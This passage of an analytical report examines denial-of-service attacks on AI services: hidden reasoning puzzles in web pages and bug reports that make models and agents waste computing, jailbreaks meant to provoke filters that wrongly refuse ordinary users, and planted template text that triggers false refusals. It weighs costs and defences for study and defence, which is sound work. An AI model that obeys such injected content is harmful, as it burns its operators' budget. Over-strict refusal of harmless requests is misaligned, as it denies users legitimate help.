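| Billing by the token | 10,000 requests | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Free tier | 1,000 accounts, each sending 10 requests | Only the cost of getting the accounts | AI company, $1,000 |
| Flat subscription | One $20 account sending 100 requests a day for 30 days | $20 | AI company, $280 after the fee |
| Shop's public assistant | 10,000 requests | Nothing | Shop, $2,000 |
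| Agents reading a web page | 10,000 visits to a page with a hidden puzzle | The cost of publishing the page | The agents' operators, about $280 |

Under token billing, the company makes its usual profit on a wasteful request and loses money only if it runs short of processors and other customers have to wait. With a flat subscription, the attacker in the example spends $20 to waste $300 worth of computing.

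The shop is in the worst position. It pays the AI company retail prices for the attacker's usage, so the company has less financial reason to stop the attack. The shop can protect itself by limiting the length of answers or requiring customers to log in, but both make the assistant less useful.

The last arrangement is the hardest to aim at a chosen target. Whoever publishes the page can't choose which agents will read it, and the harm is spread across visitors at about 3 cents per visit. To hurt a particular company, an attacker would have to plant the text where that company's agents are likely to find it, such as in a bug report or an email.

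### Usage limits and what they cost

The simplest defence is to cap the length of a response. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a server with eight graphics processors, after replacing one in ten ordinary requests with an attack.

| Longest response allowed | Computing time taken by attacks | Fall in ordinary requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
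| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

Ordinary requests would have fallen by 10% even if the attacks had used no extra computing, because the attacks took their place. The ordinary requests were short factual questions, so attacks would take a smaller share on a server that handles harder work. The tightest cap helped considerably, but it would cut off many legitimate answers, since the average response to a competition problem was nearly three times as long as the cap allowed.

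Limits on the number of requests don't always protect a small server. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent a small model on four consumer graphics processors ten requests a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each request took about four minutes of computing. After about 80 requests, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Capping answers at 1,024 tokens barely helped. A cap of 128 tokens kept the server stable but limited answers to about a paragraph.

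In the examples that Li and colleagues priced, finding inputs that made commercial models give long answers cost 2 to 44 cents in fees. They didn't try to overload any commercial service, and ten requests a minute would be negligible for a service with thousands of processors. Their results apply mainly to universities and small firms that run their own models.

Sharing the processors more fairly worked better than a cap. On a larger server, Li and colleagues gave each request 1,024 tokens at a time, then sent it to the back of the queue. The service stayed up, but honest users waited longer for long answers, and the researchers warn that many attackers acting at once could still clog the queue.

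A spending limit protects the budget, but attackers may still be able to disrupt the service. Przymus and colleagues capped each repair at $2, so 10,000 malicious reports could cost at most $20,000. A firm could also set a daily budget of, say, $100, but an attacker could use it up with about 115 bogus reports, which cost 3 cents to write. Honest reports would then have to wait until the next day.

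Screening inputs first makes sense when it takes less work than the step it protects, as with the bug reports, but it has to recognise the attack. Two detectors working together flagged only 1.6% of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, and three commercial or open-source guardrails flagged none of the hidden puzzles in *OverThink*. Having another model paraphrase outside documents worked better, reducing reasoning from about six times the normal amount to between 0.5 and 1.5 times. But accuracy was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack or a defence, and the paraphrasing model has to read every document.

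A provider may be able to defend itself without telling attackers from honest users. Liu and colleagues built a small program that estimates from a model's internal signals how long the response will be, and used it to train their attack. On a model it hadn't been trained on, its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true lengths. A provider could use similar estimates to put requests likely to produce long responses in a slower queue or charge more for them, whoever sent them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and honest users with hard problems would also pay more or wait longer.

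Deposits could make the sender bear some of the cost. Suppose a project asks for a refundable deposit with each bug report and keeps it if a reviewer finds the report bogus. If reviewers recognise half of the bogus reports, a deposit of $1.74 would make each bogus report cost its sender an average of 87 cents, the same as a repair run. The attacker's 10,000 reports would then cost $8,700 instead of $3. But volunteers might stop reporting bugs if they had to risk money, and someone would have to settle disputes. Przymus and colleagues suggest accepting only trusted contributors' reports for automatic repair, which avoids payments but means strangers' reports must wait for a person to handle them.

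### Provoking an over-reaction

A well-publicised jailbreak may also do damage by pushing a company to adopt stricter filters that block ordinary users. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and a new filter raises wrongful refusals from 0.05% to 0.1%, another 50,000 harmless requests are blocked each day. If each is worth 10 cents to the user, users lose $5,000 a day. Within three days the loss would exceed $14,000, roughly FAR.AI's lower limit for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models it tested.

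The closest documented case is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the stricter classifier that followed. A finding by Amazon researchers led to both. Nothing suggests that the researchers wanted this outcome, but a hostile group could try to provoke the same reaction.

Anthropic's defences against copying also inconvenience some honest customers, but the copiers wanted the models' answers, so that harm was incidental.

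Some attackers could exploit a safeguard's mistakes directly. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), researchers added text to a user's saved prompt template, which made a safeguard reject the user's harmless requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this as denial of service, along with attacks that waste computing power. The attacker needs a way to alter the template, and the user can fix the problem by finding and deleting the added text. The researchers ran the experiments on their own computers and harmed no live service.

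A company can reduce the damage by deciding in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before it tightens its filters for everyone. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks could serve this purpose. But minor jailbreaks would stay open for longer, and a company might misjudge which ones are minor.

### Whether anyone has tried it

As of late 2026, no publicly documented campaign appears to have aimed mainly to exhaust an AI company's budget or provoke it into over-blocking. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) describes a "huge coordinated campaign" involving more than 15,000 accounts, but those accounts were trying to copy OpenAI's model. Przymus and colleagues cite cases in which text planted in software projects' tickets triggered actions by AI tools, but they describe none of these as attempts to run up a bill.

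This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company may not want to admit that an attack was expensive, and it may not be able to tell an attack from heavy use. Honest users also waste a lot of computing. Liu and colleagues cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users' politeness to ChatGPT was costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

A state or a large company could afford an attack on that scale. Anthropic linked roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copying. If each were a $20 subscription used as in the earlier example, together they would cost $480,000 a month and waste $7.2 million worth of computing. But anyone able to run that many accounts could use them to collect valuable answers instead, as the copiers did.
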